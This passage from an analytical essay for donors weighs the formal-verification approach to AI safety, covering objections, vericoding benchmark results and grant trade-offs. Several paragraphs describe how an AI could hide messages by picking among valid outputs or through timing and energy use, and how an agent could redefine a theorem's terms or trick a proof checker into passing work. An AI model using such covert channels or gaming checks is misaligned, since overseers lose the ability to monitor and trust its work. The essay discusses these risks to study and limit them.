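Ammann largely concedes the objection about the social world. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, or to work where the outcome depends on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds rightly complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the agenda is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. A donor could ask each applicant to name one system, perhaps a power grid, for which a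 guarantee is possible and a failure would be very serious.

The second objection is that nobody can fully specify harm. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require a perfect measure of our own uncertainty. She answers that a specification can list the states a system must avoid without defining harm in general. For example, engineers can require a power grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, which is harder with values that developers have trained into a model.

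It is possible to write a precise rule for grid frequencies, but no one knows how to write a comparable rule against misleading people. Even for a grid, someone must decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and at what price. ARIA treats this as an open research problem and wants methods that let the people affected deliberate over such choices.

### Large networks, late results and reluctant developers

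Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of a large neural network, the numbers it learns in training, "just completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers can prove limits on the behaviour of much smaller networks, but for large ones Ammann and Omohundro would check what the network produces instead of trying to prove things about the network itself.

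That answers the objection, but if several outputs would pass the check, an AI system could choose among them to send a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. A looser rule would limit the number of acceptable answers. With 1,024 of them, the choice can carry up to 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One commenter noted that the time or energy the system spends on an answer could also carry information. Requiring a unique answer also works much better for tasks like sorting a list of numbers, which has only one correct result, than for tasks like writing a sorting program, which can be done correctly in countless ways.

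The fourth objection is about timing. Dickson accepted that AI would help people find proofs, but he thought modelling and specification were the harder steps. If those steps need superintelligent AI, the help will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and point out contradictions long before AI is superintelligent, while people keep reading and correcting the result. She also limits the agenda's target to AI systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly but can't yet discover new physics, though nobody knows how long that stage will last.

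Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. That defence gets weaker every year, and in May 2026 ARIA still listed convincing demonstrations among the results it hoped Safeguarded AI would produce before the programme ends in late 2027.

Finally, developers may refuse to build AI this way. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Verification takes extra work, though it is becoming much easier. The systems would also be less useful, because an AI that may act only when someone has written a specification can't do jobs that nobody knows how to specify. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work such systems could still do, and nobody in the exchange gave a figure.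 Omohundro believes that AI which accepts formally stated problems and returns proved solutions could solve anything people want solved, but people would first have to state the problems formally. Developers will probably accept the restriction only where customers or regulators insist on it, and ARIA now thinks an early international agreement to require it is less likely than before.

### Has AI made proofs cheap?

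In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues at the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT, including Max Tegmark, published *A benchmark for vericoding*, the largest test of whether AI can write verified programs. The paper defines "vericoding" as having a language model take a formal specification and write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software documentation and earlier benchmarks. They are written in Lean, Verus and Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier).

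In one task, the model has to write a program that adds two binary numbers and prove that it works for every pair of inputs. The numbers are written as lists of 0s and 1s with the ones digit first, so [1, 1] is 3 and [1] is 1. Given those two lists, the program could return [0, 0, 1], which is 4. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to have the right value. If the checker rejects an attempt, the model is given the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts, or ten for a set of problems about very large numbers. The researchers also screened for cheating, such as commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof.

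| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main comparison | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the bottom row. A user with only one model would have done noticeably worse. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver finds many proof steps, while in Lean the model must supply more of the argument. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models had seen far more Lean proofs about mathematics than about programs.

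The Lean scores soon looked out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Tegmark's student Leo Yao gave models a search tool for Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 calls per task. GPT-5.4 then solved 95.0 percent of 423 Lean tasks from the benchmark. The nine models in the original study had solved about 31 percent of the same tasks between them. When Yao tested newer American models with something close to the original method, and without letting them reason first, the scores hardly changed. Most of the gain therefore came from better tools and more chances for the models to correct themselves.

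Later agents did well on parts of real projects too. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on 100 proofs from 11 software projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. Claude Code and Codex, which are general coding products, completed 93 to 100 of them without special help. The range falls to 82 to 89 if proofs may use only Lean's standard assumptions. The 100 tasks cost $68 to $157 in total, or roughly a dollar each.

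Progress in mathematics was similar. Bursuc and colleagues reported that in August 2025 a specialised system solved just over half of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate contest. By October 2026 Lwin reported machine-checked proofs for all 672 problems in the version he used, at an average of $4.72 each. Lwin was testing his employer's system, so an independent repeat would be useful. But a checker had to accept every proof, which leaves less room for exaggeration than in most company benchmarks.

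The models still fail at most harder programming tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) covers classical algorithms, such as those for searching networks of connected points, and concludes that vericoding is "far from solved". GPT-5.3 Codex got 43 percent right in Dafny and 12 percent each in Verus and Lean. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent verified only 28 percent of the hard tasks in a set based on competitive programming. The models in *AlgoVeri* had only 8 to 15 rounds to repair their work, so agents with Yao's budget might do considerably better.

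The tests therefore show that AI has made many proofs cheap to produce, especially short ones. Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The 6,657-line xv6 kernel shows that much larger proofs are possible, but two leading specialists planned that proof. Lwin also reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote a 28,600-line proof about a logical system, with strategic advice from a person.

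### Was the specification right?

A valid proof can rest on a bad specification, as happened in both the xv6 project and the vericoding benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes from the benchmark for each language and source. They judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated from the original. So in nearly a quarter of these cases, the model had solved a different problem from the intended one.

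An AI system can also change the meaning of the statement it was asked to prove. Suppose the theorem is that 9 is the greatest number in the set {3, 5, 9}. "Greatest" normally means that a number is in the set and nothing in the set is larger. If an agent redefines the word to mean only that the number is in the set, it can also "prove" that 3 is the greatest. Lwin's software checks for this kind of substitution, and a second AI agent reviews each proof without seeing how the first one found it. These precautions protect a specification that people have already written, but they can't show whether the specification is a good one.

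A specification can also spell out the algorithm, which lets the model copy the method instead of working it out. Scores that count such solutions as successes overstate how well AI can program from a description of the result alone. *WybeCoder* (2026), which raised scores on one Lean benchmark from 15 to 55 percent at small computing budgets, uses a language model to detect these solutions.

These benchmarks don't test the world model either, because their tasks cover only programs and mathematics. A donor would learn almost nothing from a perfect score about whether anyone can model a power grid well enough, let alone the people who depend on it.

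For a donor, the most useful missing test would measure how well people and AI systems notice a bad specification. Some of the material for it exists, because Bursuc and colleagues published the specifications that failed their quality checks so that others could practise repairing them.

### Would someone else pay?

Donors often look for neglected causes, because the first people to fund a subject can pick the best projects. How neglected this agenda looks depends on which funding they count. A $1 million grant would raise the private core total since 2023 by about half. It would add 6 percent to the core and tools totals combined, or about 1 percent if the donor also counts the £59 million for Safeguarded AI. The first comparison suits a donor who wants a formal definition of harm. For a donor who wants better proof software, even 1 percent is too high, because it leaves out AI companies'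 spending.

An idea can also be neglected because other funders looked at it and found it weak, though there is little evidence that Open Philanthropy did so here.

The benchmark results weaken the case for funding AI provers. AI companies built Claude Code and Codex for ordinary programmers, and both turned out to be good at proofs. Donors would be paying for something these companies already sell and have strong reasons to improve.

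Specification tools are a less clear case. A company with valuable code will pay to get its own specifications right, and Amazon may already have paid Atlas for such work. But a company has less reason to publish a test that shows where its own tool fails, or to fund specifications for a public danger that none of its customers will pay to prevent. The value of a grant also depends on when a company would have built the same thing. A grant that brings it forward by two years could still be valuable if dangerous AI arrives soon.

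### How much money can the specialists use?

Atlas Computing named funding, talent and jobs as the constraints on formal verification. Money can create jobs quickly, but training people to fill them takes years. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, $1 million pays for five of them for a year and $20 million pays for a hundred. A funder who tried to hire a hundred at once would probably take many of them from universities and ARIA's projects, so the field would gain fewer than a hundred specialists.

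As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money in its tooling area but still had some to give out for applied projects. That could mean good applied teams are scarce, or only that ARIA was holding money back for later applicants.

AI agents let each specialist do more, but people still have to review the specifications. So the field can probably make good use of several grants of around $1 million, particularly if some of the money goes to training reviewers. Spending $50 million well in a year would be much harder.

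### If only the narrow results work

Ammann argues that secure software would be worth having even if the agenda achieved nothing else. An AI system that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, but a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind helps only the defenders. Verified software could protect power grids and water supplies. Some commenters added that it could stop spies from stealing an AI company's models and help contain a model that its developers don't trust.

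Hatfield-Dodds likes this work too, but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". Both of them can be right, because secure software reduces the danger from a stolen or escaped model but not from a model that gives a government bad advice. Funding secure software lowers the risk that a grant achieves nothing. But it is also the part of the agenda that companies and governments are most willing to fund, so a donor should count only the security that others wouldn't have paid for.

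### A hypothetical $1 million

All the numbers in the following hypothetical comparison are invented. The measure is how many serious flaws each grant would remove that would otherwise have remained. A serious flaw here is a mistake that could let an AI system or an attacker do great damage.

The first grant pays five people for a year to build a tool that shows engineers what their specifications wrongly allow. The tool has a 20 percent chance of working. If it works, it catches 10 serious flaws a year for five years. There is a 50 percent chance that no company would have built something similar. The expected result is:

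0.2 × 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 5 flaws

The second grant pays a team to test current AI models for a year. The team finds 20 serious flaws, and the developers fix 80 percent of them. They would have found half of those without the grant:

20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 flaws

On these numbers testing is better, but several plausible changes reverse the ranking.

| Changed assumption | Specification tool | Testing | Better grant |
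|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | Testing |
| The tool has a 40 percent chance of working | 10 | 8 | Tool |
| The tool stays useful for ten years | 10 | 8 | Tool |
| Developers would find three-quarters of the flaws themselves | 5 | 4 | Tool |
| The tool is out of date after two years | 2 | 8 | Testing |
| An 80 percent chance that a company builds the tool anyway | 2 | 8 | Testing |

With everything else unchanged, the tool becomes the better choice once its chance of working passes 32 percent or its useful life passes eight years.

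The comparison also treats all serious flaws as equally bad, which is the assumption donors will disagree about most. Someone who expects AI systems to break into any computer that has a weakness might value a flaw in critical software at twice a flaw found by testing a model, so the tool would score 10 against 8. Someone who worries more about models that deceive their developers might value the software flaw at half the model flaw, which lowers the tool's score to 2.5.

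If proofs become easier to produce, that doesn't clearly make either grant the better choice. If people verify much more software, the tool might catch 20 flaws a year instead of 10. But companies would also have more reason to build one themselves, so the chance that the grant makes a difference might fall from 50 to 25 percent. The grant's expected effect would still be 5 more flaws caught a year.

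The donor could also find out more before choosing. Suppose $100,000 pays for a rough version of the tool and a trial in which engineers look for mistakes that someone has planted in specifications, half of them using the tool and half without it. If the tool helps, the other $900,000 goes into finishing it. If it doesn't, the money goes to testing. A working tool is worth 25 flaws in this example, so if the trial is reliable and results shrink in line with the budget, the donor can expect:

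0.2 × 22.5 + 0.8 × 7.2 = about 10 flaws

That is better than either grant alone. Real trials are less reliable, but the donor risks little. If they learned nothing from the trial and spent the remaining $900,000 on testing, they could still expect to remove more than 7 flaws, compared with 8 if they had spent everything on testing.
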